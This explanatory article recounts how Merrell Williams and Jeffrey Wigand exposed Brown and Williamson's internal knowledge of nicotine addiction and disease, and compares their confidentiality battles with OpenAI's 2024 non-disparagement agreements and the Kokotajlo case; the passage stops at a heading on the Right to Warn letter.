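# Tobacco whistleblowers Jeffrey Wigand and Merrell Williams compared with AI lab whistleblowers

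## Merrell Williams and the copied Brown and Williamson documents

A whistleblower is an insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger in an organisation to someone able to act on it. Confidentiality agreements, which forbid revealing an organisation's non-public information, commonly restrict such disclosures. So do non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticising the organisation, even on the basis of public facts. An employer may also retaliate by dismissing or otherwise punishing an employee for making a disclosure. Since 2024, disputes over what staff of AI companies may disclose have centred on such agreements and on retaliation. Similar disputes arose in the American tobacco industry in the 1990s, when Merrell Williams and Jeffrey Wigand exposed what the cigarette maker Brown and Williamson knew about nicotine and disease.

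Brown and Williamson, of Louisville, Kentucky, belonged to the British group BAT Industries. *the cigarette papers* (Weiner, 1996), an article for The Nation, describes Brown and Williamson as the third-largest tobacco company in the United States, with domestic sales of $2.4 billion in 1993. On 14 April 1994 its chairman, Thomas Sandefur, and the heads of six other tobacco companies testified under oath before a House subcommittee on health. Representative Ron Wyden asked each of them about addiction. "I believe that nicotine is not addictive," Sandefur answered, according to the transcript *Testimony of the 7 CEOs of Big Tobacco*, and five others used nearly the same words. The seventh, James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds, said that cigarettes did not meet the classic definition of addiction. *Cigarette Chiefs Steadfastly Deny Smoking Kills* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) reported that the executives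 also said they were still not convinced that smoking causes lung cancer or heart disease.

### From the law firm to Congress

Wyatt, Tarrant & Combs, Kentucky's largest law firm, hired Williams in early 1988 at $9 an hour. He had a doctorate in theatre, had lost several teaching posts and had worked odd jobs. The firm was defending Brown and Williamson against lawsuits over smoking and health, and Williams sorted and classified company documents for the defence. The job gave him access to hundreds of boxes of documents, according to *Stealing the Truth* (Pringle, 1996), a profile for The Independent based on interviews with him. Supervisors watched the analysts, and a guard at the door was assigned to check bags. Williams first took notes on scraps of paper and hid them in his socks. Later he carried documents out under an old back brace in his lunch hour and copied them.

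In 1990 Williams looked for someone to take the documents. He approached Richard Daynard, a law professor sympathetic to the anti-smoking cause, and a well-known journalist. Both thought the papers were too dangerous to accept, and Daynard told him he would go to jail. The firm laid Williams off in March 1992, and he took a final bundle with him on his last day.

Williams changed his plans after a heart bypass operation in 1993. He smoked Kools, a Brown and Williamson brand, and blamed the company for his illness. His lawyer, Fox DeMoisey, proposed that he return the documents and then seek damages for his heart disease and for the distress of reading them. Williams returned a sealed box but kept copies. DeMoisey said that if the claim did not settle, he would sue and "immediately demand production" of the same documents, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported, which would have brought them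 into open litigation lawfully. To settle, the company would have had to pay $750,000 to Williams and a further $1.75 million to his children over time.

The firm sued Williams in September 1993 for breach of contract and various torts (civil wrongs), and Brown and Williamson joined the suit within days. A Kentucky court ordered Williams to surrender any documents he still had. It also issued a temporary injunction that barred him from disclosing or using anything he had learned on the job, even by discussing the documents with his own lawyer. In April 1994 the judge, Thomas Wine, acknowledged that Williams might have found material that contradicted the industry's public claims about smoking, but he did not think this justified Williams's methods.

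By then Williams had moved to Mississippi, where he gave a set of copies to Richard Scruggs, a lawyer who had grown rich on asbestos cases and was preparing to sue the tobacco industry. Pringle dates the move to 1994, which would put the handover after the injunction that forbade it. Scruggs and Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, flew the papers to Washington and gave them to Henry Waxman, chairman of the subcommittee that questioned the tobacco executives. On 5 May Waxman wrote to Brown and Williamson asking for its nicotine research from the 1960s. The New York Times ran its first article on the papers on 7 May, and a day later Waxman said in a radio interview that someone had evidently stolen them from a law firm. (The online text of the 1995 appeal ruling in the case misprints the dates of the letter and the article as March, before the hearing they followed.)

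That same month, Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), received a box of 4,000 pages. The sender's name on the return address was "Mr. Butts", a cartoon character who talks children into smoking.

### What the papers showed

The most quoted item is a memo of 17 July 1963 by Addison Yeaman, Brown and Williamson's general counsel. It contradicts Sandefur's 1994 testimony to Congress that nicotine is not addictive. Yeaman was planning the industry's response to the US Surgeon General's forthcoming report on smoking, and in passing he discussed research on how nicotine acts on the body. He wrote, "Moreover, nicotine is addictive," and described the company's business as selling an addictive drug.

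Yeaman's memo is less of a confession about cancer than people often think. Frontline, the American documentary series, reproduces long extracts in *Addison Yeaman Memo*, with a caption stating that he admits cigarettes cause lung cancer. In the text, he lists lung cancer among the charges he assumes the Surgeon General's committee will make, and adds that the company challenges them. But elsewhere in the memo he puts the odds of clearing cigarette smoke as "greatly against success", and thinks it probable that researchers will find some combination of its constituents conducive to cancer. He expected to lose the scientific argument but did not concede it. He advised the company to pay for serious research and put a voluntary warning on the packet. He reasoned that the warning would also help in court, because juries had been finding that smokers accepted the risk.

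Other documents concerned the lawyers' part in the science. Company lawyers warned staff off phrases such as "the search for a safer cigarette", which implied that existing ones were unsafe, and internal reports used the code name "Zephyr" for cancer. Glantz and his colleagues analysed the collection in five articles, which the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA) published together on 19 July 1995 after sending them to eight reviewers instead of the usual three. The lead article, *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), concluded that Brown and Williamson and its parent had recognised more than thirty years earlier that nicotine is addictive and that smoke is "biologically active", for instance carcinogenic. The evidence came from the anonymous box, Congress and the private papers of a former BAT officer, so the conclusion does not rest on Williams's copies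 alone.

The article also infers from the lawyers' conduct that the company did not truly doubt the link between smoking and disease. The lawyers steered scientists away from certain lines of research, and the article reasons that a company with real doubts would have had no reason to fear the results. This is plausible but not conclusive, since such a company might still worry about how a jury would interpret an ambiguous study. No such inference is needed on addiction, because Yeaman stated outright that nicotine is addictive.

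### The company's claim to the papers

Brown and Williamson pursued the copies wherever they surfaced. In mid-May 1994 it obtained subpoenas against Waxman, Wyden and several news organisations. The two congressmen were to bring the papers to the offices of the company's lawyers, and under Judge Wine's order only those lawyers could ask questions. In February 1995 the company sued the University of California as well. Its argument, in both places, had three steps:

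1. Williams stole the papers.
2. The papers were privileged. Attorney-client privilege keeps communications between a client and its lawyers about legal advice out of others' hands, and a related rule covers material that lawyers prepare for litigation.
3. The company may therefore recover the papers from whoever now holds them, or at least inspect and copy them.

Judges disagreed about whether to treat Williams's taking of the documents as theft. Judge Harold Greene, who heard the congressmen's challenge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, questioned the word "theft" in *Maddox v. Williams* (1994) because no prosecutor or grand jury had charged Williams with anything. In *Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp. v. Merrell Williams* (1995), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit thought it fair to assume that Williams had stolen the papers, partly because Waxman had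 said so on the radio.

They also assumed the second step without having seen the documents, and they were probably right about some papers and wrong about others. According to Weiner, the JAMA articles described how the company sent its most damaging research to its legal department so that it could claim privilege, but a laboratory report does not become legal advice because a lawyer files it. The Yeaman memo, in which a general counsel weighs how various policies would affect litigation, is a much better candidate for privilege.

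The company lost on the third step when Greene quashed the subpoenas to the congressmen on 6 June 1994. He relied on the Speech or Debate Clause of the US Constitution, which protects members of Congress from being questioned elsewhere about their legislative work, and on the Supremacy Clause, which places federal law above state law. Under the Supremacy Clause, he held that the right of federal health and safety authorities to hold evidence of a public danger, or of its concealment, "clearly prevails over purely private claims involving contracts or torts". Otherwise, he reasoned, a company could conceal such evidence by calling it stolen or confidential and suing over that. He added that people have a constitutional right to inform the government of violations of federal law, and that this right protects them from retaliation.

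This is the most quotable passage in the litigation for defenders of whistleblowers, but the D.C. Circuit did not uphold it. The court affirmed the result on the Speech or Debate Clause alone. In its last footnote, it rejected the Supremacy Clause ground, which the congressmen had declined to defend. It also dissociated itself from Greene's remarks about the likely content of the papers and the company's motives, and it saw no public interest in encouraging Americans to steal documents and pass them to Congress.

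The remaining issue was Congress's immunity. The appeal judges held that a demand for a committee's files intrudes on Congress's work as surely as a lawsuit against its members, however slight the intrusion. But they doubted that Congress could keep any stolen document it liked, and gave the example of a thief who passes a psychiatrist's records of an unpopular figure to a committee. This possible exception did not help Brown and Williamson, because the company still had the originals and could not explain why it needed copies. It said it needed Congress's set to prove damages against Williams and preserve its privilege, but the court could not see how copying would serve either purpose.

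The university had no such immunity and won on different arguments. Glantz had moved his box to the UCSF library because his office was too small for all the people who wanted to see it. The library's reading room could take only one visitor at a time, so the librarians decided to scan the papers for a CD-ROM and later for the web. Brown and Williamson learned of the collection in January 1995, when a lawyer suing it in Mississippi told the court that the papers were already public. The company's lawyer, Barbara Caulfield, then went to the library and demanded that it return the papers, close them to readers in the meantime, and hand over a list of everyone who had seen them. The library refused. The company sued, and its investigators watched the reading room.

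In court the university pointed out that the library held only copies and that nothing was missing from the company's files. The company was therefore asking a judge to suppress information, and the plan to publish online made this look like prior restraint, a court order that stops publication in advance. American courts have been very reluctant to grant such orders since the Pentagon Papers case, when the government tried to stop newspapers from printing leaked documents about the Vietnam War. The San Francisco Superior Court ruled for public access on 25 May 1995, and the California Supreme Court rejected the company's appeal on 29 June, according to *Tobacco Industry Documents*, a page by the CDC, the US public health agency. The university began to post the papers within a day. A company spokesman complained that anyone could now "steal documents and launder them" through the library,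 and Weiner, who plainly sided with the university, found that hard to dispute.

Neither these rulings nor any later one decided whether Williams himself was liable. Greene expressly gave no opinion on a suit for damages between the private parties. The appeal judges ruled on Congress's privilege, and the California courts ruled on a library's right to keep and publish what it had received. Williams remained under the Kentucky injunction, and in 1996 the company was claiming more than $1 million from him. According to the Los Angeles Times obituary *Merrell Williams Jr. dies at 72; former paralegal fought Big Tobacco*, Brown and Williamson eventually dropped its suits against Williams and Scruggs, the two men gave up their claims against the company, and no prosecutor brought charges.

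### Whether Williams was a whistleblower

The company replied that Williams was a thief who had always hoped to profit. The sequence of events partly supports this. He first used the papers effectively to support a private claim for $2.5 million, and if the company had paid, it would very likely have insisted on his silence. Scruggs later provided him with a $110,000 house, a $15,000 sailing boat and $3,000 a month for more than a year. When a company lawyer asked why anyone would pay him that to do nothing, Williams replied that it was because he was good-looking. Both men denied trading the papers for the house and boat, and Williams spoke of a loan. The Los Angeles Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Scruggs also paid him $1.5 million when the litigation ended.

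A second objection would apply even if Williams had never taken any money. He worked for the company's lawyers, and clients speak frankly to lawyers because they trust everyone in the firm to keep what they say confidential. The Ramsey Law Library wrote in a note on his death that one could call him a hero, or call what he did "the ultimate violation of attorney-client privilege".

In Williams's favour, he began copying years before he had a claim to pursue, and by Pringle's account he tried to give the papers away in 1990, three years before he asked for money. He turned to the company only after the people best placed to use the papers had sent him away. The papers described a real danger, and they ended up with a congressional committee that was investigating that subject.

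The definition of a whistleblower does not mention motive, and Williams qualifies for passing on the papers in 1994. His 1993 demand was different because it went only to the company, sought damages for himself, and warned nobody who could have protected smokers. Whistleblowing therefore does not describe the whole episode, but calling it theft leaves out his later disclosure of the papers.

Williams's motives matter less because nobody had to take his word. The company said he had picked a biased selection, which is a fair worry about any leak. But later litigation forced the cigarette makers to open millions more of their files, so anyone can now check his selection against the rest. The UCSF archive began with 1,381 Brown and Williamson documents and held more than 24 million, from several industries, by May 2025, as Glantz (2025) notes in *ABC Day One story on tobacco industry documents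 available here*. Glantz also remarked that Caulfield's demand for the papers' return as company property had resolved any doubt about whether they were genuine. Jeffrey Wigand's disclosures drew on his memory of working at the company, so they depended far more on whether people believed him.

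## Jeffrey Wigand's confidentiality agreement and the 60 Minutes interview

Jeffrey Wigand joined Brown and Williamson on 1 January 1989 as its head of research and development. He had a doctorate in biochemistry and nearly twenty years' experience in health care and biotechnology, but none in tobacco. He earned about $300,000 a year and managed 243 staff and a budget of more than $30 million, according to the Vanity Fair profile *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (Brenner, 1996). Wigand said he took the job because the company wanted a less harmful cigarette and he expected to make a difference.

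Wigand said the trouble began in September 1989, when scientists from the BAT companies met in Vancouver. He said a company lawyer, Kendrick Wells, then cut the minutes to three pages to remove anything that could hurt the company in court. Records that surfaced later support much of this. In 2012 Wigand testified in a Montreal class action against Imperial Tobacco, another BAT subsidiary, which had handed over three versions of the minutes. *Day 92* (2012), a blog post from a series that followed the trial, says they ran to 15, 12 and three pages. Only the longest contains the word "addiction" or records a decision to phase out research on how smoking causes disease.

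The three versions of the minutes do not show who made the cuts, and Wells testified that the chief executive had assigned Wigand to revise them. Wigand's account also changed. In the 1990s he said the minutes had been cut from about 15 pages (he said 18 on television), but at the Montreal trial he said he had first seen the 15-page version while preparing for that trial.

Wigand blamed his dismissal on a dispute over coumarin, a sweet flavouring. The company had taken it out of cigarettes but still used it in Sir Walter Raleigh pipe tobacco. In late 1992 he read a report by the National Toxicology Program, a US government body, with evidence that coumarin causes cancer in rats and mice, though tests on rodents could not settle whether it endangered people. He wanted it out at once and said that Thomas Sandefur, then the company's president, refused because sales would suffer. Sandefur became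 chief executive in January 1993, and on 24 March the company fired Wigand, citing poor performance and communication. Its lawyers later acknowledged the use of coumarin but called it "entirely safe for humans", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says*.

### The lifelong agreement

Wigand left with severance pay, health insurance for his family and a duty of confidentiality. The insurance mattered because one of his two young daughters had spina bifida and needed expensive daily care. Some months later he complained about the package to a friend at the company, who told his former boss. Brown and Williamson sued him for breach of contract, arguing that even the severance terms were confidential. It also cut off his pay and insurance, according to CBS 60 Minutes' *Jeffrey Wigand Ph.D* (1996), the programme that eventually carried his interview.

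Brown and Williamson used a remark about Wigand's pay to get him to agree not to discuss its products. The company restored the insurance only after he signed a new, stricter, lifelong confidentiality agreement. Brenner describes its terms as so broad that Wigand risked a breach by discussing anything about the company.

Wigand later said that if the company had left him alone, he "probably would have gone away". But by September 1993 he was looking for a way to speak. That month he asked Andrew McGuire, a campaigner for fire-safe cigarettes, to introduce him to members of Congress who could force him to testify, so that he could speak without choosing to break his confidentiality agreement.

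### Regulators and reporters

McGuire passed Wigand's name to Lowell Bergman, a producer on 60 Minutes, CBS's investigative television programme. Bergman had received a crate of papers about cigarettes and fires from inside Philip Morris, a rival cigarette maker, and he needed a scientist to explain them. CBS paid Wigand $12,000 to do so for a report it broadcast in March 1994. Wigand said in the Baltimore Post-Examiner's *Tobacco whistleblower Jeffrey Wigand goes on the record about 'The Insider'* that his contract ruled out any questions about Brown and Williamson.

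In April he watched on television as Sandefur testified to Congress about nicotine. According to Frontline's *Jeffrey Wigand*, this convinced him to talk to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which was investigating whether to regulate cigarettes as drugs. He explained cigarette chemistry to its staff and may have helped them request specific papers from Brown and Williamson. Brenner notes that a regulator without such guidance could expect a tobacco company to deliver ten tons of documents. It is unclear whether Brown and Williamson knew of his help. Frontline describes secret meetings with the FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, but 60 Minutes reported that Wigand notified the company before he spoke to federal investigators. That April an anonymous caller twice threatened his daughters.

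Wigand initially told the Justice Department much less. In a deposition (sworn testimony taken before a trial) about cigarette fires, he said that a safe cigarette was impossible and that, as far as he knew, Brown and Williamson had never committed fraud. He was still under his severance agreement and later claimed to have followed the advice of the company's legal department. If so, the agreement contributed to misleading sworn testimony as well as keeping him quiet. The company later cited the same testimony as evidence that Wigand was a liar.

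Wigand's severance terms ended in March 1995, and in August he recorded an interview with Mike Wallace of 60 Minutes about Brown and Williamson. Bergman promised in writing that CBS would not broadcast the interview without Wigand's permission. The network also agreed to indemnify him if the company sued him for libel.

### Why CBS stopped the interview

On 12 September 1995 Ellen Kaden, CBS's general counsel, warned the programme's senior staff of a "grave, grave risk". She was worried about tortious interference, the civil wrong of inducing someone to break a contract with a third party. James Goodale, who had represented the New York Times in the Pentagon Papers case, told the American Journalism Review that to win such a claim, Brown and Williamson would have to prove that Wigand had breached a contract, that CBS had induced the breach, and that CBS's actions were not in the public interest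 (Shepard 1996, *Fighting Back*). Goodale also noted in the New York Law Journal that some states do not recognise the tort.

Tortious interference claims appealed to companies because they avoided the question of whether a story was true. Truth defeats a libel suit, but an interference suit alleges wrongdoing in how the journalist obtained the information, so truth helps the defense only as part of a public-interest argument.

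CBS dropped the interview in early November. On 12 November 60 Minutes broadcast a tobacco report without it, and Wallace told viewers that management had forbidden its use. He did not mention the consulting fee, the libel cover or Wigand's veto over the broadcast. The Wall Street Journal revealed these arrangements four days later, and Reason's *Tobacco Row* (1996) criticised Wallace for leaving them out. The arrangements made Kaden's fear look more reasonable, because several lawyers had told Shepard that CBS was vulnerable only if it had given Wigand something of value.

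In a 1997 interview, PBS's *Mike Wallace reflects on the 60 Minutes tobacco story controversy*, Wallace recalled that Kaden thought the company might sue for $10 billion to $15 billion in Kentucky, a tobacco state where CBS would probably lose. The lawyers said CBS would then have to post a tenth of that as a bond before it could appeal. A billion-dollar bond could badly damage CBS even if a higher court later threw out the claim. ABC had just apologised to Philip Morris and agreed to pay about $15 million in legal fees to settle a libel suit.

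But the claim looked weak. The $12,000 was for work on a different company's papers, and the libel cover would not have protected Wigand if he lost a breach-of-contract suit. Goodale thought CBS would win easily on the public interest. Henry Kaufman, a lawyer for a media defence group, said that no such claim had ever succeeded against a published story. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *MSG revives legal theory that once haunted 60 Minutes* reports that courts in New York, California and Florida have also dismissed such claims under the First Amendment's protection of the press. The foundation, which campaigns for journalists, adds that the claims still deter reporting because a newsroom must pay to defend itself.

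Critics of CBS suggested that money had influenced the decision. The network was about to merge with Westinghouse, and three executives involved in the decision, including Kaden, stood to receive between $1.2 million and $2.1 million each. CBS's chairman, Laurence Tisch, controlled Loews, which owned the cigarette maker Lorillard. His son Andrew ran Lorillard and had testified beside Sandefur in 1994, so a report that accused Sandefur of perjury could also implicate Andrew. In late November Lorillard announced it was buying six cigarette brands from Brown and Williamson. A CBS spokesman said the merger had not influenced the decision. Tisch denied any part in the decision or the purchase, and no evidence has emerged that he gave an order.

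Wallace privately asked a contact at CNN whether it would run the interview, and was told that its lawyers would allow it. This suggests that CBS's finances made a difference, although CNN had neither paid Wigand nor promised him anything. The two explanations are compatible, because a lawsuit that CBS would probably have won could still have frightened off a buyer. Most likely, the pending merger made a modest legal risk look intolerable. The case for a link with the cigarette brands is weaker and rests almost entirely on timing.

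### The Mississippi deposition

The New York Daily News obtained a draft transcript and published Wigand's name and main allegations on 17 November 1995. Four days later, Brown and Williamson sued him in Kentucky for theft, fraud and breach of contract. LDRC's *MediaLawLetter November 1995* (1995), a newsletter for media lawyers, reported that the company accused him of seeking only personal gain. A Kentucky judge then ordered him not to disclose what the company called trade secrets.

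Mississippi was suing the tobacco industry to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. Its lead lawyer, Richard Scruggs, had helped take Williams's documents to Congress and now also represented Wigand without charge. Wigand received a subpoena to give evidence and travelled to Pascagoula, as Cornwell reported in *Whistleblower set to put a match to tobacco barons*. About 15 tobacco lawyers waited for him at the courthouse on 29 November. He hesitated after another of his lawyers warned that he could go to jail when he returned to Kentucky, and he arrived very late.

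Wigand testified, and Judge William Myers sealed the deposition, according to The Seattle Times' *Tobacco Insider Interviewed* (1995). The Roanoke Times' *Tobacco Informant Questioned* (1995) reported that Wigand also spent several hours that day with lawyers from the Justice Department's antitrust division. Brown and Williamson asked for a contempt of court finding. In early December the Kentucky Supreme Court suspended the order against him and agreed to hear his appeal, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Kentucky court gags tobacco researcher, Mississippi court orders him to testify* (1995).

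The Wall Street Journal obtained the sealed deposition and published extracts on 26 January 1996. CBS showed part of its interview that evening, and 60 Minutes broadcast a full report on 4 February. The subpoena had changed the legal position because a court process had required Wigand to give the information, so nobody had needed to persuade him to break a contract. Once the Journal had printed it, CBS could also say that it was repeating public information. Wallace later recalled that management thought the tobacco company could no longer sue, though on air he said that a lawsuit was still possible.

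The broadcast depended on a leak as well as the subpoena, because Myers had sealed Wigand's testimony and the public would not otherwise have learned of it. Testifying did not end the Kentucky suit against Wigand. The broadcast also doesn't show why CBS had held back the interview in November, because by the time it aired, Westinghouse owned the network and Lorillard had acquired its new brands.

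In the deposition, Wigand said that Sandefur had lied to Congress. He testified that Sandefur and other officers had often said "we're in the nicotine delivery business". He told CBS that the company manipulated nicotine without adding any, by using ammonia compounds to help the lungs absorb it faster. Brown and Williamson's lawyers denied that Sandefur had lied and said that Wigand's accounts of his conversations with Sandefur were false.

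Good independent evidence supports the claim about ammonia. A Brown and Williamson handbook for tobacco blenders described the process. An expert witness in a later Minnesota trial testified that the companies' internal documents linked ammonia to a more potent "free" form of nicotine, according to the Minnesota Daily's *Professor tobacco companies*. In 2006 a federal court found that the cigarette makers had made false statements about addiction and about how they designed cigarettes to deliver nicotine, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group. The perjury charge was harder to prove because Sandefur had testified about what he believed. Talk of a nicotine delivery business shows how executives saw the product, but it does not quite establish that he thought the product was addictive.

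### The campaign to discredit him

Wigand said Brown and Williamson had kept his scientific diary when it fired him, so his credibility was an obvious target. The company hired private investigators and a publicist, John Scanlon, who told journalists that Wigand was a habitual liar. The investigators compiled a 500-page file, in which they accused him of shoplifting, spousal abuse, lying on his CV and making false claims for damaged property, including one for $95.20 in dry cleaning.

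The company gave the file to the Wall Street Journal, whose reporters checked it. On 1 February the paper reported that "scanty or contradictory evidence" supported many of the serious allegations, and that the claim that Wigand had pleaded guilty to shoplifting was "demonstrably untrue". Gordon Smith, a lawyer for the company, insisted that the file contained no material inaccuracies, but it omitted the good performance reviews Wigand received in his first three years. The Justice Department began to investigate Scanlon and the company for possible witness intimidation, and 60 Minutes made the campaign a large part of its report.

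Some of the claims in the file had a basis. Wigand's wife cited spousal abuse when she filed for divorce, and the couple gave conflicting accounts of the incident behind the charge. But his earlier testimony that he knew of no fraud was the only item with much relevance to his evidence about tobacco.

The Williams documents made the personal attacks less effective, because Bergman could check Wigand's account of addiction and disease research against them. But they were not fully independent confirmation, because Wigand had read thousands of pages of them after leaving the company and told Brenner that they transformed his understanding of what he had seen there. The Vancouver minutes and the records on coumarin are better tests of his reliability because they concern events he took part in.

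### The settlements of 1997 and 1998

Brown and Williamson kept suing Wigand after the broadcast. It demanded material from CBS for the case, but a court held that the broadcast already gave it "ample proof", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. On 20 June 1997 the major cigarette makers reached a national agreement with the state attorneys general, which Frontline reports freed Wigand from the industry's lawsuits. The courts therefore never finally decided whether his confidentiality agreement could cover a danger to public health.

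Nader noted in *Tobacco Settlement* that the agreement restricted marketing to young people but needed approval from Congress. He doubted that the industry had surrendered, because tobacco shares were rising. Congress never approved the agreement, and the companies settled with the states instead. Leckrone's *Mississippi Settles Lawsuit with Cigarette Makers* (2023) dates the first of these settlements, with Mississippi, to 3 July 1997 and puts the eventual total at $246 billion. Most of that came from a $206 billion settlement between four companies and 46 states in November 1998, which Capital News Service expected to be the largest civil settlement in American history (*State gets more than 4 billion in tobacco settlement*, 1998).

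Scruggs gave both men much of the credit, telling Brenner in 1996, "None of this would have happened without Jeff and Merrell Williams." Frontline later called Wigand's deposition "the single most important evidence that would emerge from within the industry". Neither source was independent, since Scruggs had backed both men and Bergman was the correspondent for Frontline's programme on the tobacco deal.

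Liggett's break with the rest of the industry was another important cause. Liggett, the smallest of the major cigarette makers, settled with several states in March 1996, about six weeks after the 60 Minutes broadcast. Wigand's testimony may have added to the pressure, but Liggett's main shareholder, Bennett LeBow, also had a commercial motive, because he hoped to take over the much larger R.J. Reynolds business. In March 1997 Liggett signed a further deal with more than 20 attorneys general, according to the Washington State Attorney General's *Precedent setting tobacco settlement announced* (1997). The company admitted that cigarettes are addictive and harmful and promised the states a quarter of its pre-tax profits for 25 years.

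Liggett also agreed to surrender internal documents and waive attorney-client privilege. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Tobacco Company Admits Smoking Leads to Cancer* that some of the documents recorded joint discussions with its rivals' lawyers, and that the rivals obtained a court order to block their release. According to The Independent, Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, called these papers the most incriminating yet. A year earlier he had told 60 Minutes that Wigand's information was the most important ever to come out against the industry. Because he made such similar claims about both, his statements are a poor guide to which mattered more.

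Minnesota's lawyers used the state's lawsuit to force the tobacco industry to produce 33 million internal papers, so they didn't need an insider to obtain them. That was far more than in any earlier case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Settles Minnesota Lawsuit for $6.6 Billion*. By comparison, Stanton Glantz received 4,000 pages.

Williams and Wigand probably mattered most between 1994 and 1996, when few states had sued and the industry had a long record of beating its opponents in court. They gave the states reason to think the companies' files and executives could supply the proof earlier plaintiffs had lacked. By 1998 the states had Liggett's admissions and a huge collection of documents that the companies could not dismiss as stolen or as the word of a disgruntled employee. The states might well have won large settlements without either man, but probably later.

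## What AI lab staff agreed not to say, and what they have said

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign an agreement much like Wigand's. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed its terms on 17 May 2024. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog, she wrote that it forbade former staff to criticise the company "for the rest of their lives", and that even acknowledging the agreement was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign it, or later broke it, could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights they had already earned.

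The ban covered even criticism based on publicly known facts, as Bullock and Arnold note in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025). Losing equity was a severe penalty because equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay. Business Insider reported that Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, called the threat to take it back "egregious and unusual".

### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's retreat

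Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and safety at OpenAI for two years, focusing on forecasting. He resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. On 11 May he wrote on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, that the equity he had given up was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets later valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin group that supports insiders at AI companies.

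Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI but was "not sure what I'd want to say yet". He still owed the company the duty of confidentiality he had accepted when he joined.

Kokotajlo's refusal to sign mattered because the secrecy clause had kept the practice hidden. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explained that everyone before him had signed and then could not talk about it. A LessWrong post cited by AIWI estimates that more than 500 people may have signed.

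OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the Vox article. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He wrote of the clause that allowed it to do so, "i did not know this was happening and i should have", according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. The company then told former employees that their equity was safe whether or not they had signed. It promised to drop non-disparagement from its standard exit papers and to release people who had already agreed to it, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. So Kokotajlo seems to have kept his equity.

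Leaked documents cast doubt on the executives' claims of ignorance. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. But according to Vox's follow-up report, as quoted by the blogger Hasnain, a separation letter with Kwon's signature required departing employees to sign a release within 60 days to keep their equity. Gizmodo reported that Altman had also signed documents that put former employees' equity at risk. Executives can sign corporate papers without reading every clause, so Altman's signature does not prove what he knew. Kwon's account is harder to believe, because the letter stated the condition in one plain sentence.

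Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later said in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about what he knew of the company's practices. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms in its own severance agreements. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones.

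The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. According to AIWI, Anthropic scored ten out of ten in the January 2026 edition for stating that its agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. OpenAI and Google scored seven. Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies scored zero because they had disclosed no such protection.

### The complaint to the SEC

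In July 2024 anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, to investigate the company's agreements. The SEC forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible breach of securities law to its staff. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) lists four alleged violations:

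- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.
- The agreements were themselves confidential.
- Staff had to give up the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

The complainants wanted the SEC to fine even companies that had already corrected their contracts. Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave the letter to the Associated Press (2024). On 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked Altman for the revised agreements and a record of every request employees had made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities.

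The SEC has announced no action against OpenAI over the complaint, but it still enforces the rule. In May 2026 it fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that made former staff waive whistleblower rewards, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). The fourth allegation against OpenAI is very similar. The SEC may have examined OpenAI's contracts and found no case, or it may never have pursued the complaint.

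### How the terms compare with Wigand's

| | Wigand's agreement with Brown and Williamson | OpenAI's exit agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What the company threatened | Loss of severance pay and family health insurance, and a lawsuit | Loss of all vested equity |
| How long the duty lasted | For life | For life |
| What it covered | Company information, in terms so broad that any discussion of the company was risky | Company information, and all criticism, even from public facts |
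| Whether the terms were secret | The company claimed that they were | Yes, and so was the agreement's existence |
| How it ended | The tobacco settlement of June 1997 freed him from the company's lawsuit | OpenAI gave it up in May 2024, after the press exposed it |

Brown and Williamson wanted to keep what Wigand knew confidential, while OpenAI's non-disparagement clause also restricted the opinions former staff could express. This difference mattered less in practice, because Wigand could hardly have criticised his former employer without discussing what he knew.

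Wigand signed because his daughter needed the health insurance. Kokotajlo was threatened with the loss of a fortune, but he had a real choice. Refusing to sign also left him in a stronger legal position than Wigand. CBS feared a lawsuit for inducing Wigand to break a contract, but a reporter could ask Kokotajlo for his opinion of OpenAI without inducing a breach, because he had never promised to keep it to himself. He was no better off than Wigand when it came to confidential facts, since his original duty of confidentiality still applied.

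OpenAI also backed down much faster than Brown and Williamson. It probably had more to lose from a long fight, because it depended on a small pool of researchers who were paid in the same equity it had threatened to cancel. Brown and Williamson could offend scientists with less risk. But no court ruled on either agreement, and Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promise did not change the law. Another AI company could still offer its staff similar terms. Bullock and Arnold think that a court might refuse to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower, but that fear of a lawsuit could silence people anyway.

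### The Right to Warn letter

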